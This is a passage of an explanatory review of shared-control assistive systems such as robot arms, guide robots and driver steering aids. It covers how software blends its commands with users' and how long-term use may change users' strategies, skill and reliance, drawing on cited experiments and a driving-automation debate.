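# How assistive AI that shares control changes its users' habits and skills

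## What shared control is and what it can change in a user

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. Suppose a wheelchair user wants to pick up a bottle from a table using a robot arm controlled by a joystick. The user pushes the stick roughly toward the bottle. Software estimates from the push which object the user wants, computes how the arm should move to reach it, and sends the motors a mixture of the user's command and its own. Roboticists call this shared autonomy, and they also build it into wheelchairs, surgical tools and remotely operated robots. Lane-keeping assistance in cars is a related technology.

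Steering a robot arm with a joystick is hard because the arm has six or seven joints and the stick moves in only two directions. Without help, the user has to steer in stages, switching the stick between modes. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people use a game controller to operate a seven-jointed Kinova arm with a camera on its wrist. When the task was putting two objects on pedestals, participants pushed the stick far less with help than without it, and they finished sooner. But in another task, the experimenters tested a version of the software whose list of possible goals lacked the object participants had to grasp. The arm kept veering toward the two objects on the list, participants did worse than with the joystick alone, and one protested that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop".

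Those sessions lasted 48 minutes on average. Someone who uses such a machine every day to eat, drive or work may do so for years, and over that time may start to steer differently, get better or worse at steering alone, or stop watching what the machine does. Researchers disagree about which of these changes to expect, and about whether designers should prevent them, tolerate them or make use of them.

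### Sharing and trading control

The terms "shared control" and "traded control" come from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank described control as shared when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and as traded when they work on it at different times. In traded control, the person hands the task over, supervises, and occasionally takes it back. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) that one car can use both. If the steering wheel nudges the driver's hands while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed.

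De Winter and colleagues define shared control narrowly, as a person and a machine both working in the same loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A warning light does not qualify, because the driver still has to decide and act. Nor does the computer that stabilises some military aircraft, because no pilot could do its job. By this definition, an AI assistant that drafts code for a programmer to accept or reject gives advice and does not share control, so findings about robot arms apply to it only by analogy.

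Robotics papers are looser with the term. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) counts all-or-none switching, traded control included, as one kind of shared control.

The kinds of shared control also differ in what the user's hand feels. In haptic shared control, the machine applies forces to the wheel, pedal or stick. The steering wheel still turns the road wheels directly, so the driver feels each correction and can resist it. In blended control, as in the robot arm example, the stick has no such link to the arm. The user feels no correction and can tell only from the arm's motion that software has altered the command. People can miss this. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), eight people guided a robot to grasp objects, and some followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control.

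### How the machine mixes its command with the user's

The standard method for shared control has three steps. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, call them goal inference, assistance generation and arbitration. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes roughly the same steps as intent estimation, planning and policy blending.

Goal inference commonly uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

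P(goal | all pushes so far) ∝ P(latest push | goal) × P(goal | earlier pushes)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The software computes the right-hand side for every object, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To calculate P(latest push | goal), it needs a model of the user. Aronson and Short use a common model in which the probability of a push grows exponentially with how good that push is for reaching the goal, so the modelled user mostly steers well but sometimes makes mistakes.

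Suppose a bottle on the right and a cup on the left are at first equally likely to be what the user wants. The model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a push to the right if the user wants the bottle and 0.2 if the user wants the cup. One push to the right raises the bottle's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

Next the software computes the best action for the goal. In Belsare and colleagues' method, this is a step of fixed length straight toward the object. Choosing an action is harder while several goals are still plausible, and many methods wait for one goal to stand out before they help. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues asked 23 people to use a joystick to bring a fork above one of three bites of food. A method that waited helped only 31% of the time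 and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence it needed. Their own method weights every goal by its probability and picks the motion that helps most across all of them, so the arm can turn the fork and approach the plate before it is clear which bite the user wants.

The last step mixes the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa named it policy blending:

action = α × machine + (1 − α) × user

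Here α is the assistance strength, the machine's weight in the final action. At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. Trading is a special case where α jumps between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older techniques fit the same formula, including force fields that push the arm away from obstacles and systems that take over close to the target. *BlenDAgger* (2026) still uses the formula, with the same definition of α, to let people correct a learning robot. Designers can fix α or let it vary from moment to moment, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. Belsare and colleagues let α rise with the software's confidence in its guess, but only to 0.8, so that the user always keeps some influence.

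Suppose the user pushes weakly toward the goal, with a command of 0.2, while the machine's command is 1.0, full speed toward the goal. At α = 0.5 the arm moves at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. At α = 0.8 it moves at 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The table gives the result for other user commands, with the machine's command still at 1.0.

| User's command | Result at α = 0 | Result at α = 0.5 | Result at α = 0.8 |
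|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0 (stick released) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −1.0 (full reverse) | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Shared control multiplies any error in the user's command by 1 − α before it reaches the arm, where α is the AI's share of control. At α = 0.8, only a fifth of the error gets through. The user's effort also matters less. Tripling the push on the stick from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the speed by less than a tenth, and a user who lets go still gets 80% of the speed that perfect steering would bring. So if the user chooses to sit back, a system that formally shares control can behave much like one that trades control between user and AI.

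As the bottom row shows, at α = 0.8 the arm keeps moving forward even when the user pushes fully backward. The user regains control only if the opposing push also lowers the software's confidence, and α with it. Dragan and Srinivasa saw this happen when the robot headed for the wrong object. People pushed against it, the confidence fell, and the robot followed them again. Pushing back worked poorly when the true goal was missing from the list, as in the failed grasping task, because the arm was always close to some object that the software mistook for the target.

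### The assumption that users carry on as before

Goal inference relies on the user acting as they would without help. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, modelled a person who acts "without knowledge of assistance". In the 2017 feeding paper, Javdani and colleagues explicitly assume that the user changes neither goal nor actions because of the help. Aronson and Short call this the stationarity assumption.

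A change in habit is a change in what the user does in a given situation, and total effort is a poor measure of it. With help, the robot arm reaches the bottle sooner and spends less time in awkward positions, so even a user who responds to each position exactly as before will push the joystick less overall. The drop in joystick input that Belsare and colleagues measured is therefore consistent with either no change in the user's habits or a large one.

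Bayes' rule needs the assumption because the probabilities that go into it describe a person steering the arm without assistance. In the bottle-and-cup example, a user may notice that the arm gets there anyway and start giving the same lazy push to the right whichever object they want. The push no longer indicates their goal, but the software still raises the probability of the bottle from 0.5 to 0.8. Or if the arm tends to overshoot, a user who wants the bottle may learn to brake it with a push to the left, which the software counts as evidence for the cup. Milder changes cause smaller errors. If a push to the right is now twice as likely from someone who wants the bottle as from someone who wants the cup, but the model still uses four times, the software becomes confident too quickly but still tends toward the right object.

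A related problem arises when the software treats the arm's own motion as a sign of what the user wants. The software moves the arm toward the bottle, detects that the arm is getting closer, and again raises the probability that the user wants the bottle. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by inferring the goal from the user's input alone. The confidence score of Belsare and colleagues gives a weight of 0.7 to how close the arm is to an object and 0.3 to how well the user's push agrees with the machine's, so the same loop can occur. That may be part of why their arm got stuck.

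The assumption is hard to defend as psychology, but it has practical merits. It lets designers avoid a loop in which the help adapts to a user who is adapting to the help. Models with an adaptive user exist, but Javdani and colleagues judged that the one they considered needed too much computation for continuous motion. Systems built on the assumption also help people. In the feeding study, participants reached their chosen bite faster and more often with the study's proposed method than with the joystick alone, though five trials with each method gave them little time to form a habit. However, Dragan and Srinivasa had already seen users move less precisely when the help was strong, which made the users' goals harder to predict. In the journal version of their work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they named the closed loop between prediction and user behaviour as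 an open challenge.

### Strategy, skill and reliance

Saying that a user changes can mean that their strategy, unassisted skill or reliance changes, and arguments about assistive machines often go wrong by confusing these. Strategy is how the user operates the machine while the help is on, such as whether they aim carefully or give a nudge and wait. Unassisted skill is how well they perform with the help off. Reliance is how much of the control, checking or attention they leave to the machine.

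Strategy, skill and reliance can change independently. A person may steer lazily with help but as carefully as ever without it, so that only their strategy has changed. A person can also rely completely on the software without losing any skill. According to interviews that Javdani and colleagues cite, owners of assistive arms generally do not even try to eat with them, because steering takes too much effort. Someone who can eat with the arm only when the software helps has no skill to lose by depending on it. In other cases reliance may well reduce skill, since a person who leaves the steering to the machine gets less practice.

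Reliance is not bad in itself either. De Winter and colleagues treat deskilling, the loss of manual skill through disuse, as one pitfall of automation and misuse as another. They use "misuse" to mean unjustified use, typically by someone who trusts the machine more than its reliability warrants. They also list the opposite error, leaving good automation switched off. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, three of the 18 people preferred the joystick without assistance in every task, including the one where the help worked well.

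The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) calls performance during training an often unreliable index of learning, by which it means relatively permanent change in what a person can do. Bjork (1999) notes that some training conditions produce good performance and rapid improvement at the time but poor retention or poor transfer to other tasks, while others seem to slow the learner down but can make the learning last.

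Blending makes the assisted score a worse index of the user's skill. At α = 0.8 the machine contributes most of the score, so even a large improvement in the user's aim would add little to it, as the table shows. A large decline would be just as hard to detect. The only way to measure what the user has learned or lost is to switch the assistance off and compare the result with how that user did before.

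Road-safety researchers call part of this behavioural adaptation. The OECD's 1990 report *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* defined it as behaviour that may follow a change to the system of road, vehicle and user and that the people who made the change did not intend. De Winter and colleagues give the example of ships, which began to travel faster after they got radar in the middle of the twentieth century and so lost some of the safety that radar had brought.

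Under this definition, behavioural adaptation is any change in a user's behaviour that the designers did not intend. The change can be in strategy or reliance, and it need not be harmful. Designers of an assistive arm intend to reduce the user's effort, so a drop in effort is not behavioural adaptation. But if they model the user as steering the same way as before, any change in strategy counts, even a useful one, such as learning to give a short, early push so that the arm identifies the goal sooner.

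## The view that users learn the assisted machine as a new tool

On one view of assistive machines, people learn to treat the software's help as a property of the machine and deliberately adjust their steering to get what they want from it. A driver in an unfamiliar car similarly learns how hard to press the brake. Aronson and Short base this view on a psychological theory of motor learning, in which people learn to control things by comparing what happens with what they expected. A user who steered the same way with and without help would have to keep watching the arm go where they had not sent it, without learning from it.

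If the view is right, an assisted robot is a more complicated machine than the same robot without help. Each push on the stick moves the arm and also shifts the probabilities that the software assigns to the possible goals, which the user cannot see. A practised user could learn to manage both effects. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to the software would then come from users who have learned to exploit it.

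### From aiming to pressing keys at random

Aronson and Short tested the idea with a computer game in which 24 people, 21 of them students, used the arrow keys to move a spiked ball and pop drifting bubbles. The ball crossed the window in under a second, so it was hard to control precisely by hand. Everyone played three one-minute rounds, in varying order, with the assistance strength α at 0, 0.5 and 1. At α = 1, the software did all the steering and used the key presses only as evidence of which bubble the player wanted.

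Scores rose steeply with each increase in α. After every round the players wrote down their strategies, and two raters sorted the answers into seven themes. The table gives the number of answers, out of 24, that fitted each theme, and one answer could fit several.

| Theme | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific trick, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control by the player | 15 | 10 | 4 |
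| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random key presses | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Little or no input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At α = 0.5, many players pointed the ball toward a crowd of bubbles and left the fine steering to the software. One "stopped caring about accuracy". At α = 1, many stopped aiming. One player started with the method from the previous round and then "devolved to mashing the arrow keys", which worked just as well.

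Players' key presses also changed with the level of help. Aronson and Short added up how far each player's steering direction turned during a round, and this total differed between all three levels. It was highest with no help and lowest at α = 1, where some players held down a single key for long stretches. The share of time players spent pressing any key fell clearly only at α = 1, so at α = 0.5 they seem to have steered more coarsely without steering much less.

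Coarser steering does not prove a change of habit, because even a player who reacted exactly as before would probably need fewer corrections with help. The written answers are better evidence that players changed their approach, although one question asked them directly whether they had. The random key presses at α = 1 are much stronger evidence, because a player who is still aiming does not press keys at random.

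Random pressing also did unusually little harm in this game. It misled the software about which bubble the player wanted, but every bubble was worth ten points, so it hardly mattered which one the ball went to first. Random pressing would be a bigger problem for someone who wants a particular bite of food from a plate.

### Steering against a robot that pulls the wrong way

In the bubble game, players did well by going along with the help. Aronson and Short also tested whether people could cope with help that worked against them. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway for a day and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The software's only goals were three empty spots in a triangle around the cups, so its assistance pulled the gripper away from where the player wanted it. Players steered the gripper above a cup, pressed a button to lower it, and kept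 correcting its position until it closed.

Thirty people made eight attempts each. After the first four, the experimenters made the task easier for those who had done badly and harder for those who had done well, by changing both α and the speed of the arm.

| Attempts | People | α | Speed | Cups grasped | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 30 | 0.5 | normal | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
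| Last four, after 0 or 1 success | 16 | 0.2 | half | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Last four, after 2 successes | 9 | 0.5 | normal | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Last four, after 3 or 4 successes | 5 | 0.8 | one and a half times | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Everyone grasped at least one cup. Several players looked for a position above the cup where the arm would stay put before lowering it, so they had little to correct on the way down. These resting points were an unplanned result of the arm's motion combining with the software's pull. They may explain how the five best players still succeeded half the time at α = 0.8. At that setting, a full push on the stick has only a quarter of the machine's weight, so the players could not have overpowered a pull at full strength.

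One player began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. This is a sensible way to learn a machine, but software that infers goals from pushes will treat each exploratory movement as evidence of what the user wants.

Aronson and Short measured the effect of practice by comparing the first two attempts in each set of four with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, thirteen had the same number and four had one fewer. The average gain was 0.3 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56.

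Success alone does not show that people adapted, although Aronson and Short treat it as proof. A person who pushes toward the cup whenever the gripper drifts will cancel some of the pull without having learned anything about it. The gain with practice is better evidence, but nobody in the study used the arm without the false help or had a practice round, so part of the gain may come from getting used to the joystick. After the experimenters flipped the triangle of false goals for the second set, the nine people who stayed at α = 0.5 did no better (16 of 36) than in their first set (18 of 36). What they had learned may have applied only to the first layout, though nine people are too few to tell.

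Both experiments were also short, at 10 to 15 minutes per person including questionnaires. People can therefore change their strategy within minutes, but Aronson and Short chose simple tasks so that people could learn them in that time, and they caution that users may not adapt as well to more complex ones. Neither experiment measured whether using the help changed how well people did without it.

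### Three weeks with a guide robot

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed users for longer. Six blind or low-vision people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot for about an hour in each of three weekly sessions. The robot steers itself along a route. When people or objects block the way, the user can speak to those nearby or press a button that makes the robot play a phrase such as "Excuse me, please move." The paper calls this shared control, but by the narrow definition it is closer to trading control, because either the user or the robot does the asking.

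Three of the six left at least 83% of these requests to the robot in the first week and continued to do so. A fourth went from 20% in the first week to 100% in the other two, and a fifth from 0% to 20% and then 55%. The sixth started at 0%, explaining that he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people. He left 57% of the requests to the robot in the second week, when noise drowned out his voice, but only 12.5% in the third.

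The participants also learned to interpret the robot's movements. One learned that the robot edged back and forth when its software was still looking for a path, so she waited. Another intervened after 71% of the robot's obstacle alerts in the first week but only 39% in the third, when it gave four times as many alerts. Some people, out of curiosity, made heavy use at first of a button that produced a spoken description of the surroundings, then pressed it more selectively.

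This looks like people learning a tool. The clearest case is the man who used the robot's voice mainly when people could not hear his own. But by the third week, three of the six were leaving every request to the robot, which could equally be a sign of growing reliance. The crowds and obstacles also changed from week to week, and the second session took place on a different floor. With six people and no comparison group, Hata and colleagues cannot separate the effect of experience from that of, say, a noisier day.

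### Feeling the help through the steering wheel

If people learn a machine by comparing their actions with the results, feeling what the software is doing should help them learn. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) makes this case for cars. In one design it describes, the software uses a virtual spring to pull the steering wheel toward the angle it calculates is best. A stiffer spring gives the machine more authority. The driver can relax and let the wheel turn, stiffen their arms against it, or push it further in the same direction. The driver can override the software as long as they are stronger than the spring.

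Abbink and colleagues argued that, under blended control, a pilot who cannot tell what the machine is adding will find it hard to know when to disagree. The aircraft will also seem to respond differently from one moment to the next, which would probably spoil the pilot's sense of how it flies and leave them less skilled if the automation failed. The bubble and cup players show that people can learn something about blended help by eye alone, at least when the task is simple and they can see the result at once.

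In a 2022 written debate by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink argues for haptic shared control of a car, de Winter argues for trading control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. The paper grew out of ten years of classroom debates at Delft University of Technology.

Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation for as long as they are legally responsible for accidents. Carmakers hold drivers responsible even while the automation is on, so drivers must be ready to correct it at any moment. Under traded control they mostly watch, and people who only watch lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and get out of practice. Guiding forces on the wheel keep drivers steering and let them feel when the automation is reaching its limits. Abbink expects this constant involvement to slow the loss of skill. Once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers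 to take responsibility, he prefers traded control.

Abbink supports this with two simulator experiments. In one, drivers followed a gently curving road. Their largest deviations from the lane centre were smaller with haptic guidance than without it, and smaller than when the same guidance steered with no one holding the wheel. Abbink infers that driver and machine together do better than either alone. But the experiment did not test traded control, and de Winter points out that guidance too strong for drivers to override easily outperformed the drivers.

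The other experiment tested what happens when the automation fails just before a curve. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) appears to report this experiment. Ten people drove a simulated car with a force-feedback sidestick instead of a steering wheel, and the automation failed at the end of the last run. Five had been sharing control with a machine that did most of the driving, and all five kept the car on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five had been riding in a fully automated car, and all five left the road.

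If the type of control made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But the fully automated group could take their hands off the stick, so the result may show only that holding the controls helps. Abbink calls the failure silent, whereas Flemisch and colleagues report that a warning sound accompanied it. They also call the data preliminary and advise caution in using them.

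George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, ran a larger test with failures that really were silent (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026). In a simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road while the automation helped to steer, and in every assisted run it steered towards a motorcycle it had failed to detect. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering completely when the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and resumed after the driver had eased off for about a second. Drivers reacted sooner in the shared mode than in the traded mode and kept a larger time margin before a collision.

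The difference in reaction time was large, but George and colleagues measured reactions differently in the two modes. In the shared mode, they counted a reaction as starting when driver and machine pushed against each other, which might happen sooner because the driver was already holding the wheel firmly. Time to collision is a fairer comparison, and it showed a smaller advantage. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every assisted run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how alert people would be after months without a failure.

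None of this tests the claim that shared control keeps drivers in practice. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that there was little experimental evidence of long-term benefits, and said overreliance and skill retention were among the subjects that needed study.

### The case against sharing the wheel

De Winter replies that haptic shared control improves driving very little. In one simulator study that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 cm with it. On a wider road the distance fell from 23 cm to between 14 and 16 cm, a reduction of at least 30% but only 7 to 9 cm. In another study, guiding forces on the accelerator made drivers slightly worse at keeping a steady gap to the car ahead. Automation does both tasks better than people, so if accuracy is the aim, de Winter sees no reason to involve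 a driver.

The driver and the software can also steer against each other, for example when the software starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Software can predict what the driver intends, but it will sometimes be wrong, and drivers who find the forces on the wheel annoying may switch the system off. In research on commercially available cars, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found the lane-keeping uncomfortable.

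Petermeijer observes that traded control also causes annoyance. On a test track, he and others compared traded and shared control using the same automation, which steered the car too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control. It let them correct the path and keep the automation's help, but they had to push against the wheel. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off.

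George and colleagues found no clear difference between their two modes in how much the driver and the car steered against each other. In runs with more of this conflict, drivers felt less understood by the car. The car had no model of the driver and only followed a recorded path, so drivers apparently felt understood when that path suited them.

De Winter rejects the assumption that sharing control protects skill. He cites research on motor learning in which physical guidance did not help people learn a movement and sometimes hindered them. He suggests that shared control might be worse for skill than traded control in the long run, because the driver keeps switching between a wheel with guiding forces and one without. He calls the opposite claim "entirely speculative", but he has no long-term data for his own suggestion either. He also notes that drivers in one simulator study drove faster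 with steering guidance, which could offset some of its safety benefit.

### The estimate of 10, 55 and 228 collisions

One of De Winter's arguments uses an estimate of how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies. The figures come from an experiment in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020). In it, 48 people drove a simulator at 60 km/h, and pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead. The automation then steered around the obstacle.

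For one group of 16 drivers, the experimenters disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre so that the drivers could not interfere. A second group had a working wheel with strong guidance that was hard to override, and a third had guidance about a third as strong. The automation worked as intended for the first eight obstacles. On the last run, it either ignored an obstacle or swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason. The last row of the table gives de Winter's estimate.

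| | Wheel disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions when the automation worked | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Collisions when it ignored an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Collisions when it swerved for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Estimated collisions per 1,000 emergencies | 10 | 55 | 228 |

De Winter supposes that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and swerves the wrong way in the other 1%. For weak guidance this gives:

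990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 224 + 4 = 228

Nearly all of these collisions happen when the automation is working and the driver interferes with it. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to startled drivers, who tend to resist a wheel that turns by itself. With the wheel disconnected, the only collisions are the ten in which the automation fails.

De Winter adds that full automation would still lead to the fewest collisions if it worked only 75% of the time. At that rate, the same counts give about 250 collisions with full automation (the wheel disconnected), 254 with strong guidance and 264 with weak guidance. These totals are close, and below about 73% full automation does worst. The collision rates for false swerves also come from only eight drivers per group, so a difference of one driver would reverse the order.

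The estimate depends heavily on how often the automation swerves for no reason. De Winter counts these errors as a share of emergencies, but in the experiment they happened when there was no obstacle to avoid. In real traffic they could happen at any time, and drivers spend far more time in ordinary traffic than in emergencies. On the experiment's figures, full automation loses its advantage if false swerves exceed about one for every 2.7 real emergencies. De Winter's assumption of one in 99 may be realistic for a well-designed system, but the experiment did not measure it.

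The figures also come from drivers who had little chance to learn how the machine behaved. The guidance came on only when an obstacle was already in the lane, and Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the scenery and the positions of the obstacles to discourage learning. They had told the drivers that the automation would always help. Abbink, by contrast, proposes forces that the driver feels all the time. Drivers used to such forces might resist the wheel less in an emergency, or they might be just as startled, but no experiment in the debate shows which.

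Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act only at the last moment, when the task is beyond human ability. De Winter calls this a way of protecting a theory from a counterexample. The exclusion follows from defining shared control as work on a task that either the human or the machine could do alone. But a driver choosing a car cares about avoiding crashes, whether or not the system that helps counts as shared control.

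### Sharing and trading control in 2026

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between sharing and trading control should depend on the complexity of the surroundings and the time available. On a motorway, the automation can warn the driver well in advance, so trading control is reasonable if the car can also bring itself to safety. In a busy street, where the automation may fail without notice, he prefers sharing control, or at least trading it with the driver's hands kept near the wheel. He considers it plausible that guiding forces keep drivers engaged but finds little evidence for it, and warns that drivers could hold the wheel without paying attention. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the curves they draw to illustrate this compromise are hypothetical.

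When the debate was published in December 2022, Waymo was already running driverless cars in parts of some cities, and Mercedes-Benz had certification for a system that let drivers look away from the road on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h. By May 2026, according to George and colleagues, early deployments of fully automated cars had reduced some types of crash. Most driving automation on sale was still Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road and remains responsible. Under Abbink's rule, the driver and the car should share control at this level. Most of the experiments behind that advice lasted an afternoon or less, but owners may drive these cars for years.

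## The view that steady help weakens skill and attention

De Winter's doubts about the guided steering wheel draw on an older view that people who get steady help learn less from what they do and pay less attention to it. They may put in less effort, mistake the machine's corrections for their own success, forget what they no longer practise, monitor the machine poorly, or never learn to detect their own errors.

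*Proximal State Nudging* (2026), a paper on shared autonomy, treats it as established that AI assistance erodes skill in fields such as surgery and transport. De Winter and colleagues were more cautious in 2022, calling the experimental evidence from automation scarce. Most of the support for this view comes from research, much of it decades old, on how people learn and retain movements.

### Feedback that learners come to depend on

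In 1984 the psychologists Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments in which people practised a movement and were told how well they had done. More feedback improved performance during practice. But a few experiments also tested people later without feedback, and in those, people who had received less of it did better. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) explain this with what is now called the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback guides learners to the right movement, but if it comes after every attempt, they rely on it and don't learn to detect their own errors.

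Some early experiments compared feedback after every attempt with feedback after one attempt in ten, but gave everyone ten pieces of feedback, so the people with sparse feedback practised ten times as much. Schmidt and Shapiro corrected this flaw with a task in which students moved a slide back and forth along a track, trying to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups of 16 made 102 attempts each and learned their time after every attempt or after every third. Two days later, without feedback, the group that had received less tended to make smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. They report a larger benefit from holding back all feedback until the end of a set of attempts.

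Later reviews weakened the case. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or afterwards. It also found that the studies were far too small to settle the question. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) had already concluded that the reversal between practice and later tests appears only in particular laboratory tasks and after extensive practice.

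Those reviews cover feedback that arrives after a movement, whereas shared control changes the movement itself. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) describes an experiment closer to shared control. Participants practised moving to a target while either being physically guided or hearing their results, and this help was either frequent or became rarer with practice. Those who had frequent physical guidance retained the movement worst. This supports de Winter's suspicion of guiding forces, though it is one experiment on a simple movement.

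### Slacking

Rehabilitation engineers noticed a different problem when they built robots to help patients move after a stroke. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) calls it slacking, an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. A person who slacks may not know that they are doing less, unlike the players in Aronson and Short's bubble game, who chose to mash the arrow keys and could describe that choice.

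Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, measured how this works in healthy people walking on a treadmill. To imitate an injury, a robot pushed each person's left leg upward every time it swung forward, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. At first people stepped too high. Over tens of steps they learned to push back, and when the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, their steps went wrong again for a while. This aftereffect is a sign they had learned to anticipate the push.

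In Emken and colleagues' model of the learning, the walker's muscles produce on each step a fraction of the force they produced on the last step, plus a correction for the last error. That fraction averaged 0.76 in earlier measurements. If errors vanish, the force falls by about a quarter with every step, and after five steps about a quarter of it is left.

The robot can also help by cancelling part of its own push whenever the walker steps too high. Robot and walker both reduce their force when errors are small, and whichever does so more slowly ends up countering the push. Emken and colleagues tested this on four people by having the robot keep 90% of its help from one step to the next. It ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the aftereffects were much smaller than after practice without help. The walkers learned little because the robot had cancelled most of the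 push they would have learned to resist. When the robot reduced its force faster than the walkers did, they learned to resist the push.

In *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, stroke patients using an arm robot also slacked, reducing their own output and letting the device do the work. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less. This is a correlation, and patients with worse injuries might both push less and recover less. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot with no measures against slacking, and in the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

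Slacking does not always appear. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* reports an experiment with a leg exoskeleton in which neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on the support. The stroke survivors could see how well they did on each step, which may have kept them trying. The healthy participants mostly had no such display, but they had only 50 steps of continuous support, perhaps too few for the habit to form.

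### Taking the machine's corrections for one's own

If a robot arm drifts left whenever it moves forward, and software cancels most of the drift, a user who pushes the stick straight ahead sees the arm go almost straight. The user naturally concludes that their own push produced this result, when the software did, and so has little reason to learn the slight push to the right that the arm needs without help.

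*Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* cites earlier experiments as evidence that people adapt to the whole environment, including the guidance, and that what they learn then interferes with their performance when the guidance is gone.

The view that users learn the assisted machine as a new tool describes much the same process. The two views differ on what happens when the help is off. If people can keep two sets of habits and switch between them, as someone who owns two cars does, learning the assisted machine does not weaken their unassisted skill. If the new habits overwrite the old ones, they lose that skill, and beginners who learn only the assisted habits never develop it. Aronson and Short did not test which of these happens.

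Users who credit themselves for the AI's corrections could also misjudge their own skill. They may see no need to practise, or may switch the help off in conditions they cannot handle. The risk seems greatest in blended control, where users cannot feel the corrections. But a user can misjudge their skill without losing any, so researchers would have to measure confidence and performance separately.

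### A model of learning from smaller errors

A short calculation shows how smaller errors can lead to less skill. Suppose a machine has a constant fault, such as the leftward drift, and let x be the share of it that the user has learned to correct, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Without help, the remaining error is 1 − x. Assistance of strength α removes part of that, so the error the user feels is

e(t) = (1 − α)(1 − x(t))

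From one trial to the next, the user keeps most of what they had learned and adds a correction in proportion to the felt error:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e(t)

A is the share of learning that survives to the next trial, and B is how much the user learns from an error. If A = 0.98 and B = 0.1, a user without help feels an error of 1 on the first trial, and x rises from 0 to 0.1. With help at α = 0.8, the user feels an error of 0.2, and x rises to 0.02.

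Learning levels off when the gain from each error just replaces what the user forgets. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives

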